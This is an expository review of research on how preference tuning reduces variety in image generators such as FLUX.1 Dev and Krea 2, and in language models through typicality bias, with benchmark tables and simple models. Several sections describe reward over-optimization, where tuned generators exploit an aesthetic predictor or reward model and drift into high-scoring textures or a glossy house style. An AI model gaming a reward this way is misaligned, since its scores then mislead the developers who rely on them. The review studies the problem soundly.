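### The typical over-optimized picture

Kang and colleagues show pictures from four successive stages of a DRaFT run. As the scores rise, the subjects dissolve into abstract textures, and the backgrounds of different pictures develop similar patterns. Lee and colleagues also found repetitive backgrounds in pictures from DDPO and DRaFT.

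Abstract textures score surprisingly well, given that the predictor gave WikiArt's abstract paintings a median of only 4.94. Optimization probably found pictures unlike any that people had rated, whose embeddings happen to give a high weighted sum. Several tuned generators average above 7, a score that only two of the museum's 249,351 images reached.

Choosing the best of a generator's ordinary pictures would raise the score much less than tuning does. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) tested this with SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion XL. Keeping the highest-scoring of 800 pictures raised the average only from 5.34 to 5.71. The comparison is rough because the generators differ, but an average of 7 or 8 suggests that tuning has pushed the features people like well beyond their usual range. Because the ratings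 are fixed, this is exaggeration rather than escalation.

Loss of variety and exaggeration often occur together, but either can occur without the other. When DRaFT tuned Stable Diffusion XL, DreamSim diversity fell by a third while ImageReward rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91, so the pictures became more alike without fitting their prompts any worse. When DRaFT tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a KL penalty, the pictures stayed varied, with LPIPS diversity falling only to 0.59, but ImageReward dropped from 0.90 to 0.23, presumably because many pictures had lost their subjects. ImageReward only approximates human judgment, so new human ratings would better show how far the pictures had overshot.

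Collecting new scores doesn't fix the overshoot if they come from the same predictor. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a substitute reward model on the predictor's scores, then updated it over four rounds with scores for the generator's latest pictures. One version of an earlier method, SEIKO, reached a LAION score of 7.80 after 15,360 scores, but its ImageReward fell to −1.69 and its DreamSim diversity was only 0.24. The predictor still gave high scores to pictures in which people could no longer find the animal, though people would probably have marked them down.

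### How much of the gain developers can keep

Defenders of tuning can reply that these failures come from training too long or with poor methods. The simplest remedy is to stop early. After 100 epochs, DDPO had made nearly half of its eventual gain in LAION score, while LPIPS diversity had fallen by only 0.02 and ImageReward had risen. After 200 epochs, it had made 72% of the gain but had also suffered 47% of the diversity loss it would show at its highest score. Between epochs 400 and 500, all three measures got worse. Stopping early can therefore keep a useful part of the gain, though not most of it, with little loss of diversity. Developers also have to track diversity and prompt fit to know when to stop, because the LAION score was still rising long after both had begun to fall.

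KL penalties have mixed results. Adding one to DDPO left LPIPS diversity at 0.47 after 400 epochs, compared with 0.48 without it. With DRaFT, a penalty kept about three-quarters of the gain in score and cut the loss of variety by about two-thirds. But training took 220 GPU hours instead of 1.7, and the images matched their prompts almost as poorly as without the penalty. Results would differ at other penalty strengths, but these cases are consistent with the theory that staying close to the starting model doesn't by itself protect variety.

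DAV, a newer method, searches in each round for a range of high-scoring pictures, then trains the generator to reproduce them. This training heavily penalizes the generator for leaving out any kind of picture that the search found, whereas DDPO can drop it more easily. DAV's pictures were about as varied as DDPO's after 300 epochs, with twice the gain in score and no loss in ImageReward. But LPIPS diversity still fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Each search starts from the latest generator, so the preference for high-scoring pictures can compound from round to round. A KL penalty brought diversity back up to 0.58 but cut the gain in score by more than a third.

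Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, combines information about how to raise the score with a KL penalty and a store of earlier pictures. It raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's aesthetic score from 5.46 to 7.87, while LPIPS diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.56 and DreamSim diversity from 0.75 to 0.58. ImageReward rose from 0.93 to 1.14. The results resemble DAV's, but the two papers share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

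Some of the loss seems to come from inefficient training rather than from the ratings. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* also tested LOOP, which compares several pictures made for the same prompt before each update. Using more pictures per prompt raised both reward and variety, so developers don't always have to give up one for the other. Liu and colleagues, who used other rewards, caution that a generator can gain in both and still make pictures less like the original model's.

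Kim and colleagues left the generator unchanged and trained a separate network to adjust the random noise from which each picture starts. They found no evidence that this reduced variety, but the LAION score rose by only 0.12 points, less than a fifth of DDPO's gain in its first 100 epochs on a different generator.

DAV and SQDF reach LAION aesthetic scores of about 8 without lowering ImageReward, which is good evidence that their pictures still fit the prompts. This doesn't show that people prefer a picture scoring 8 to one scoring 7, because so few real pictures score that high on the LAION scale that there is little to compare.

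## FLUX tuned on human preference scores

Experiments with FLUX.1 Dev, an image generator that Black Forest Labs released for public download in 2024, show that reward models often fail to protect variety even when they take the prompt into account. The LAION predictor scores a picture without regard to its prompt, but newer reward models score the two together. They could in principle favor dim photographs when someone asks for them and bright ones when someone asks for those, which should protect variety at least across prompts.

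### How HPS scores a picture

HPS, short for Human Preference Score, is a series of reward models trained on people's choices between generated pictures. HPS-v2.1, the version used in most of these experiments, is a CLIP model with further training on such choices. It turns the picture *x* and the prompt *c* into embeddings and takes the cosine of the angle between them as the reward:

$$r(x,c) = \cos\big(e(x),\,e(c)\big).$$

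A perfect match would score 1, but FLUX.1 Dev's pictures average about 0.31.

A picture can score well because it shows what the prompt describes or because it has qualities that raters liked across many prompts, and you can't tell which from the score alone. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture that was supposed to be minimalist but came out oily and over-rendered. A person gave it a low score, while HPS-v2.1 gave it a high one. When the researchers added a word like "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture, its score fell, so the gloss had apparently raised the original score even though nothing in the original prompt called for it.

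### Why scoring pictures one at a time favours a template

Two of the methods for tuning FLUX.1 Dev, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, are versions of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the generator makes a group of *G* pictures for the same prompt, and the group itself sets the standard for a good score. Each picture's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

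If four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the fourth picture more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. As in DDPO, a limit keeps any single update small, and developers can add a KL penalty.

FLUX.1 Dev has to be adjusted before this works. It is a flow model, which calculates the direction a noisy picture should move at each step. The same starting noise therefore always leads to the same picture, so the steps have no probabilities for training to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step, in a way that keeps the overall distribution of pictures at each stage the same. This gives each step a probability that training can change, as in an ordinary diffusion model.

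The reward for a picture still depends only on that picture and its prompt. If 15 of 16 portraits show nearly the same face, the sixteenth gets no credit for being different. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, work out where this leads. They divide the pictures a generator makes for a prompt into visual modes, such as particular compositions, kinds of lighting or styles. If mode *k* has share *w* and average reward *r̄*, its share changes during training at the rate

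$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\right).$$

Biologists use the same equation for competing species. A mode's share grows when its average reward is above the generator's overall average and shrinks when it is below. In the earlier three-style model, the plain, painterly and glossy styles start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The overall average is 0.35, so painterly and glossy pictures both become more common at first. As the glossy share grows, the average rises, and once it passes 0.5 the painterly share starts to shrink too, even though raters like those pictures as much as before. With no penalty, the mode with the highest average reward eventually takes over completely.

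If rewards stay constant, training for time *t* without a penalty gives the same mix of images as preference tuning with β = 1/*t*. Having users pick from many images for *t* rounds also gave this mix.

The equation simplifies what happens in practice by leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in reward and so keeps pushing the model after the styles have merged. It also treats each mode's average reward as constant. If training could improve the painterly pictures until they scored as well as the glossy ones, neither style would have to displace the other.

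Liu and colleagues address this by making each picture's reward depend on the rest of its group. They measure the DreamSim distance between every two pictures made for a prompt, cluster the pictures, and give each one a bonus of √(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pictures and *n* is the size of its cluster. In a group with 12 front views of an elephant and four side views, the bonus is 1.15 for a front view and 2 for a side view, before weighting. If side views became half the group, both kinds would get the same bonus, 1.41. A garbled elephant would also land in a small cluster and get a large bonus, so only its low quality score would reduce its reward.

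Liu and colleagues also changed the penalty. They varied how many denoising steps pictures shared and found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity. Those steps settle the layout and subject, and the later ones fill in detail. But the usual KL penalty divides by the amount of noise in a step, which makes it weakest in the early steps that matter most for variety. This may help explain why KL penalties did so little for variety in some of the experiments with the LAION predictor. Liu and colleagues instead penalized the plain squared distance from the original model's steps, and only for the first four steps.

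They tested the two changes together on FLUX.1 Dev with PickScore, a reward model also trained on users' choices. DreamSim diversity was 14% higher than with Flow-GRPO (0.158 versus 0.138), and the PickScore reward was slightly higher. Diversity still fell during training, but more slowly. The pictures also remained far from those of the untuned model; on a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, the gap shrank only from 68.7 to 62.5. The researchers ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty because they found that the penalty slowed quality gains too much for a fair comparison.

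### When the prompt asks for variety

Chen and colleagues use the term "preference mode collapse" for the narrowing of a generator's range towards the images a reward model scores highest. They built a test called DivGenBench to measure how far this collapse overrides explicit requests. A user who asks only for a portrait may not mind getting the usual face, but it is a worse failure if requests for a Cubist painting and a Baroque one both produce the same glossy illustration.

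The test has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** The prompts combine ages, ethnicities, genders and 40 features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between faces, so lower is better.
- **Styles.** The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar painting in a large set from WikiArt. The score depends on how many different paintings turn up as matches, compared with how many turn up for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean as much stylistic range as the real paintings.
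- **Layouts.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. The score is one minus the average overlap between the objects' positions in different pictures made for the same prompt.
- **Tones.** The prompts specify saturation, contrast or brightness, for example "desaturated, muted colors". The score adds up how widely the pictures vary in the three properties.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 Dev on HPS-v2.1 in four ways. The last row of the table is their own method, D²-Align.

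| Tuning | HPS-v2.1 reward | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward and lost the most variety on all four measures. Its style coverage fell by three-quarters and its tonal variety by more than half, even though the prompts specified the styles and tones. DanceGRPO came second on reward and lost 27% of its style coverage. Both generators made nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people and used their usual lighting when the prompt asked for a dark or black-and-white picture.

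Few other measures of quality improved along with the reward. Under Flow-GRPO, ImageReward and Q-Align, another quality model, rose slightly, and PickScore hardly changed. The score from an aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 5.89, and the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, fell from 0.66 to 0.52. These falls suggest exaggeration, and Chen and colleagues describe overexposed pictures as a typical result.

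People noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators compared sets of pictures from all five generators and picked the set that best delivered the variety requested. Choosing at random would have given each generator 20% of the picks. For tones, evaluators picked untuned FLUX.1 Dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For styles, they picked the untuned model 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

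Adding an ordinary CLIP score to HPS-v2.1 as a second reward, for matching the prompt, made faces about as varied as in the untuned model, or more so, and restored much of the tonal variety. Style coverage did not recover, at 0.133 for Flow-GRPO and 0.108 for DanceGRPO. The DanceGRPO figure was lower than without the CLIP reward.

### Correcting the reward's direction

Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is the direction in which the reward pushes, while KL penalties and combined rewards mostly change how strongly it pushes. Their correction follows from the experiment with the word "realistic". If adding a word to the prompt can cancel the points a picture gets for gloss, a suitable shift of the prompt's embedding should do the same without a search for the right word.

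The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers leave the generator unchanged and train a single list of numbers, *b*, that they add to the prompt embedding *e* and subtract from it. They then extend the line from *e* − *b* to *e* + *b* half as far again:

$$\tilde e = (e-b) + 1.5\,\big[(e+b)-(e-b)\big] = e + 2b.$$

The full method also rescales *e* + *b* and *e* − *b* to unit length, which this version leaves out. The researchers first train *b* to give the generator's existing pictures the highest scores against the shifted prompts. In the second stage, they keep *b* fixed and tune the generator to match the shifted embeddings instead of the originals.

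This helps, but it is less clear why it should remove a bias towards gloss. One possible reason is that the shifted prompts already fit FLUX.1 Dev's ordinary pictures well, so the generator gains less by moving towards the template. The learned shift also worked better than words the researchers chose by hand.

With the correction, style coverage rose to 0.253, well above the untuned model's 0.179. The other three kinds of variety also rose, some slightly and others substantially. The reward still increased, though by less than with DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO. In a separate comparison on 100 ordinary prompts, the 20 evaluators chose the corrected model's picture as the best of five 48.2% of the time.

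However, the comparison in the table is uneven. Chen and colleagues trained DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps but tuned the generator in their own method for only 20, and stopping early can protect variety by itself. In a better test, they kept DanceGRPO's training settings and changed only the reward. Style coverage then rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tonal variety from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the untuned model's levels. But the HPS-v2.1 reward reached only 0.319, so the generator missed about four-fifths of DanceGRPO's gain. That doesn't matter if most of the gain came from unrequested gloss, and the recovery on GenEval from 0.52 to 0.64 suggests that much of it did.

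Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce the variety that users ask for. A generator that follows instructions better will make Cubist pictures look more Cubist and Baroque ones more Baroque, which can raise variety above where it started. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' analysis, because the shift is the same for every prompt and doesn't reward differences between pictures. With enough training, a single mode could still dominate the output for each prompt, but that mode can differ between prompts. Liu and colleagues' bonus addresses sameness within a prompt, while Chen and colleagues' correction mainly addresses a house style shared across prompts.

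### Prompts for dim, clashing and unhappy pictures

The styles in DivGenBench are unusual for a generator but accepted as museum art. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested requests that go directly against popular taste. They argue that tuning generators to a single general preference overrides what individual users want, particularly when artists deliberately ask for something ugly, bleak or unclear.

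The researchers began with 300 captions of everyday photographs. VisionReward is a reward model that scores pictures on separate qualities such as lighting, colour and emotion, and its guidelines for human raters describe what a bad picture looks like on each. For every caption, the researchers chose two to four of these qualities and had a large vision-language model rewrite the caption into a prompt for a picture that was bad in those ways. One new prompt describes a dim street with a barely visible red bus, its faded colours suggesting loneliness and anxiety.

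Each generator made one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The researchers then gave both pictures and the rewritten prompt to several reward models, to see which picture would score higher. The vision-language model that had written the prompts supplied the correct answers, and it agreed strongly with human judges. Leaving out ties, the share of correct choices was:

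| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP, not tuned on preferences | 97% |
| CLIP, not tuned on preferences | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS, first version | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPS-v2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP are general models for matching pictures with text, and several of the reward models started from one of them. BLIP and CLIP did well, so the prompts weren't too complicated for models of this kind. Training on preferences seems to have made the reward models worse at the task, and each later version of HPS did worse than the one before. For the prompt about the lonely street, HPSv3 gave 14.56 to the ordinary picture of the bus and 11.89 to the one that fitted the request.

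A model could have achieved a high percentage simply by giving high scores to unconventional pictures, because the figures that Guo and colleagues report imply that the unconventional picture was the correct answer in the great majority of pairs. They also report a measure that corrects for this, on which guessing scores 0.5. BLIP scores 0.89, HPS-v2.1 0.53 and HPSv3 0.39, so the ranking still holds at the top and bottom.

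Guo and colleagues used the same prompts to examine how tuning affects the generators. They scored both of a generator's pictures against the ordinary caption with HPSv3. Because the rewritten prompt calls for features that lower the HPSv3 score, a generator that follows it should score lower. DanceFlux is FLUX.1 Dev tuned with DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP. PrefFlux is a version tuned mainly to follow complex prompts. Nano Banana is a Google model whose weights are not public.

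| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Unconventional prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

When asked for unattractive pictures, DanceFlux produced ones that scored higher than FLUX.1 Dev's ordinary pictures. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's picture for the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture for the plain caption. Guo and colleagues think FLUX.1 Dev's developers had probably tuned it for aesthetics before releasing it, so it was probably not a neutral starting point either.

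The effect varied between generators. One version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, tuned on PickScore, also made its unconventional pictures look more conventional, but its unconventional picture was the better match about as often as the untuned version's.

In a separate test, HPSv3 and DanceFlux also showed the strongest bias against negative emotions of the models tested. Fear and clashing colours have high arousal potential, while dim and blurry pictures usually have little. A preference for typical pictures would lower the ratings of all of these. An inverted U could too, since liking falls at both high and low arousal potential, so these results don't show which account of the raters is right.

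### Should a generator please most people?

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences when the user hasn't said otherwise, so their argument allows a company to choose a default that most users like. They object when a system overrides what the user has explicitly asked for, and their experiments test such requests. Nano Banana scored as well as FLUX.1 Dev on ordinary prompts and followed the strange ones far better, so a model can please most users by default and still follow unusual requests.

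Critics can also say that many of the requested qualities are technical flaws, which developers are right to train away. Guo and colleagues answer that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could count as technical, and that photographers blur pictures deliberately to convey motion or mood. An image editor that refused to blur a photograph would seem absurd. This argument is persuasive when someone asks for blur, but weaker as a guide to choosing training data, because most blurry pictures that nobody asked for are probably mistakes.

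Guo and colleagues agree that developers should prevent images that incite violence or discrimination, but they regard sadness, decay and horror as ordinary subjects of art. They think that tuning a model to suppress these subjects in the name of safety protects the company's reputation more than it protects users.

The most technical dispute is over how reward models score real paintings. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while AI images made to look attractive typically get 10 to 15. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 artworks in many styles. On some reward models, the artworks scored lower on average than images from early generators such as DALL-E mini, whose output few people would now call beautiful.

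The reward models learned mainly from AI pictures and photographs, so they may simply be unreliable on paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that generators imitate historical styles, so the scores fairly indicate how a reward model would score such imitations during tuning. They add that the gap would discourage those styles whatever its cause. This second point is stronger, because training would steer a generator away from the mood and colours of *The Scream* and the texture of a photographed canvas, even though the painting's low scores can't show which of these HPSv3 penalizes. Nor do the scores show that the people whose choices trained the model dislike Munch, since few of them may ever have compared anything like his work.

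### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

FLUX.1 Krea did best of the four FLUX models in Guo and colleagues' test, although it too had gone through preference tuning. Its developer, Krea, released it with Black Forest Labs in 2025 to avoid what many users call the AI look. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes that look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds, and quotes at length from Krea's explanation of what causes it.

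Krea's team blamed part of the problem on developers who had concentrated on things they could check, such as the number of fingers on a hand, and neglected stylistic range. Developers had also relied on a few aesthetic predictors, including LAION's, to choose training images. Large and varied preference data help with anatomy or legible text, where there is a right answer. But the team's most distinctive argument was that combining everyone's preferences is almost self-defeating in matters of taste. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both sets of choices ends up "not biased enough to make either party happy".

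Whether averaging ratings produces a bland compromise depends on how quickly people's liking falls off as pictures move away from their favourite. Suppose two users rate pictures by how ornate they are, one liking level 2 best and the other level 8, and each takes off a quarter of a point times the squared distance from their favourite. A picture at level 5 loses 2.25 points with each user. A picture at level 2 loses nothing with the first and 9 points with the second, an average of 4.5. The picture in the middle has the best average, though it is neither user's favourite. But if each user disliked everything outside a narrow range, the middle would please neither, and pictures suited to the more common taste would have the best average. Some of MusicRL's listeners could be outvoted in this way. Krea's account fits qualities that people can tolerate in moderation, such as softness or brightness,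 better than a choice between a photograph and a drawing.

The symptoms the team reported look like compromises. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's post, mixing different tastes produced simple, symmetrical compositions, softened textures and less varied colour.

Krea's solution was to tune the model to one deliberately narrow taste. The team wanted a starting model with a wide range, but most freely available generators were already tuned too heavily. Black Forest Labs supplied a raw version called flux-dev-raw. The team first trained it on fewer than a million carefully selected images and found that selection mattered more than quantity. According to *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, the set included pictures from the company's earlier model, Krea 1. The team then tuned the model on preference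 choices from the company's own labelers, who knew what look the team wanted. *FLUX 1 Krea*, a summary of Krea's post, describes the result as a useful kind of mode collapse, in which developers choose what the model collapses towards.

*The Rise of Opinionated Models* informally tests the result. Its writer had a language model describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and to OpenAI's image generator. He judged OpenAI's picture of a cat more faithful to the description but preferred Krea's. In a street scene, OpenAI's picture looked shiny to him and Krea's looked more like a snapshot. In a portrait of himself, OpenAI's version had smooth, shiny skin and a blurred background, but the blur was requested, since the description included a "soft bokeh effect". Three pictures and one person's preference are also very little evidence.

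Guo and colleagues' figures are better evidence. FLUX.1 Krea's score dropped by 4.4 points on unconventional prompts, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1 Dev and 1.1 for DanceFlux. Its pictures still showed the right subjects, according to BLIP. On ordinary prompts, its HPSv3 score was almost the same as FLUX.1 Dev's, so by this measure it lost little general appeal. Nano Banana's score dropped much more, which shows there was plenty of room for improvement.

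The comparison doesn't show which part of Krea's method helped. Guo and colleagues suggest that Krea may have preserved the model's flexibility by starting from a raw model and tuning it lightly, or by tuning it to a particular taste. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to tune flux-dev-raw to the same degree on choices from the general public. The test also doesn't measure how varied FLUX.1 Krea's pictures are when a prompt leaves the style open. By design, they should share a house style that differs from those of other generators.

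### Krea 2 needed a reward for variety

Krea later built a generator from scratch, Krea 2, with stylistic range as its main aim. In its May 2026 announcement, Krea (2026) complained that other models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice". *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the training in detail. The developers used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor images, since blur can be a deliberate choice, and collected all human preference labels from people inside the company. The final training stage used a GRPO-style method with separate rewards for general appeal, prompt-following, legible text and correct anatomy.

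Their account also gives reason to doubt that preference tuning alone causes the AI look. Early versions of Krea 2 often produced oversaturated colours before any preference tuning, and training on a small set of hand-picked images helped to remove them.

The clearest case of homogenization came from the language model that Krea 2 uses to expand people's often short prompts into detailed descriptions. Lee and colleagues tuned this model with rewards for the quality of the resulting pictures and for staying faithful to the request. They found that such a model can settle on a single safe house style that earns high rewards. Users would then see little else, even though the image generator can produce many other styles.

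They countered this by rewarding visual differences between pictures made for the same prompt, much as Liu and colleagues did with their clusters. When they gradually reduced the weight of that reward during training, the pictures quickly became less varied once the weight got too small, so they kept the reward active to the end.

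## Language models and the preference for familiar prose

Language models that write jokes and stories can lose variety, much as Krea 2's prompt-expanding model did. One likely cause is that raters slightly prefer familiar, predictable text, and tuning magnifies this preference. This would homogenize prose even if no one got bored. The preference for familiar text also works against escalation, which requires raters who want something newer.

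### A reward for predictable text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and explain it with findings from psychology. People process familiar text more easily and tend to take that ease as a sign of truth or quality. They are also less critical of text that fits their expectations, and mere exposure may strengthen the preference.

To measure how typical a text is, the researchers use a base model, which is a language model trained to predict ordinary text and not yet tuned to be an assistant. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing, so the probability it gives to a text roughly indicates how conventional the text is. They then split the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* into three parts:

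$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here *r*_true is how well the response does its job, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, and the constant α is the strength of the bias. When α is 0.5, a response that is twice as probable as an equally good one scores 0.35 higher, so raters choose it 59% of the time.

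Putting the new reward into the earlier formula for the best possible tuned generator gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}.$$

The noise cancels because it multiplies the probability of every response to the prompt by the same factor. The typicality term becomes an extra power of the starting probability, since *e* raised to (α/β) log π is π raised to α/β.

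Suppose a base model produces three equally funny jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.125, training raises these shares to the fifth power and rescales them to about 92%, 7% and 1%. Yet raters would choose the most common joke over the rarest in only 61% of comparisons. For the rarest joke to end up as common as the first, it would have to be better by 0.57 points, enough for raters judging on quality alone to pick it 64% of the time.

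In the earlier three-style model, the rarest style became dominant because raters liked it best. Typicality bias instead strengthens whatever was already common, even when raters see no difference in quality. A heavier KL penalty weakens the effect. With β at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share is 66%.

Raters who had tired of familiar text would have a negative α. If α were −0.25 and β were again 0.125, the exponent would be −1 and the rarest joke would become the most common, at 48%. Habituation could reverse the narrowing in this model, but only if it outweighed the raters' preference for the familiar.

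### How strong is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* bases its main estimate on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper uses 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the response rated more helpful is also more probable under a base model. It estimates α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

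These numbers are in a different unit from the 0.5 in the coffee example, although they look similar. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole response, whereas the estimate uses the average per token (a word or part of a word). If every response were 100 tokens long, an α of 0.57 on the average would equal an α of only 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.125, the exponent would then be about 1.05 rather than 5. For a ten-token joke, it would be about 1.46. Long responses can differ so much in total probability that even a small increase in the exponent has some effect, but the estimate is much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for a collapse as severe as the one in the example.

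Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict than a muddled one with the same facts, so some of the estimated α could reflect good writing that the correctness ratings don't measure.

The researchers also compared five base models with the choices in four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, although they had received no preference training. This test didn't control for correctness. In one dataset, GPT-4 made the choices instead of people, and agreement was about as high as in the others. The pattern therefore exists in the data developers use, but it isn't always direct evidence of human psychology.

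### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If tuning has narrowed a model to one most likely joke, asking it for a joke five times may produce the same joke each time. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, the repeated joke is that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five jokes in one request, with the probability of each. The most likely answer to that request is a set of different jokes, and the user can draw from the set according to the stated probabilities.

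The test covered about ten commercial and open models. Its diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity between responses to the same prompt, calculated from numerical representations of their meaning.

| | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list, which alone accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the gain for jokes. People also noticed the added variety. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with probabilities. The scores for stories were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the probabilities seem to have mattered more for stories. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score quality, which changed by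 less than three points out of 100 on average. They didn't report whether human readers liked the more varied stories as much.

The clearest sign that variety survives tuning comes from Tulu 3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. With ordinary prompting, diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after direct preference optimization. Asking the model to give probabilities with its answers raised diversity to about 15%, two-thirds of the base model's level. Tuning had changed the model's default answers more than the range of answers it could give. However, this doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss, because the same request could bring back variety that training had suppressed for other reasons.

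*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities. It compared the method with asking for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities changed coverage by between about -6 and +6 points, depending on the model and the form of the prompt. For questions with many short answers, a plain request for a list may be enough.

### Reward models score frequent words higher

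A reward model can also favour familiar words for reasons unrelated to its raters. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Words more common in English tended to score higher in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

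Positive words are common in English, which could explain why common words make good answers to a question about the best thing ever. When the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained clear in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence is therefore strong for "worst" and mixed for the other two. Among the exceptions, one reward model gave "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own, nearly the same score as "love".

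The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect in people but suspect a different mechanism. The language model that developers start from has already learned how common each word is, and some of what it learned may influence the scores.

Later work makes this kind of leak more plausible. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data. The Llama reward models favoured words about freedom and achievement, while the Gemma ones favoured words about love and relationships. The original language models' probabilities showed the same difference. The study concerns values rather than word frequency, but it shows that the same ratings can produce reward models with different preferences. Better ratings may therefore not remove all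 of a reward model's preference for familiar text.

### More predictable writing without a matching taste

Developers often use language models as judges in place of human raters. If tuning made a model both write predictably and reward predictable writing, replacing people with such judges could make the narrowing worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They compared each family's base model with versions from later stages of training, starting with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, followed by direct preference optimization.

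Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure predictability, the researchers used another language model to calculate how surprising each token was, on average. By this measure, the stories became more predictable mostly during supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising than the base model's, and after preference optimization they were 7.0% less surprising. For Zephyr, the figures were 24.9% and 24.0%.

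But when the researchers scored the stories with the family's own fully trained model, familiarity kept rising during preference optimization. That stage apparently moved the writing further toward patterns particular to the family, without making it more predictable to a model outside the family.

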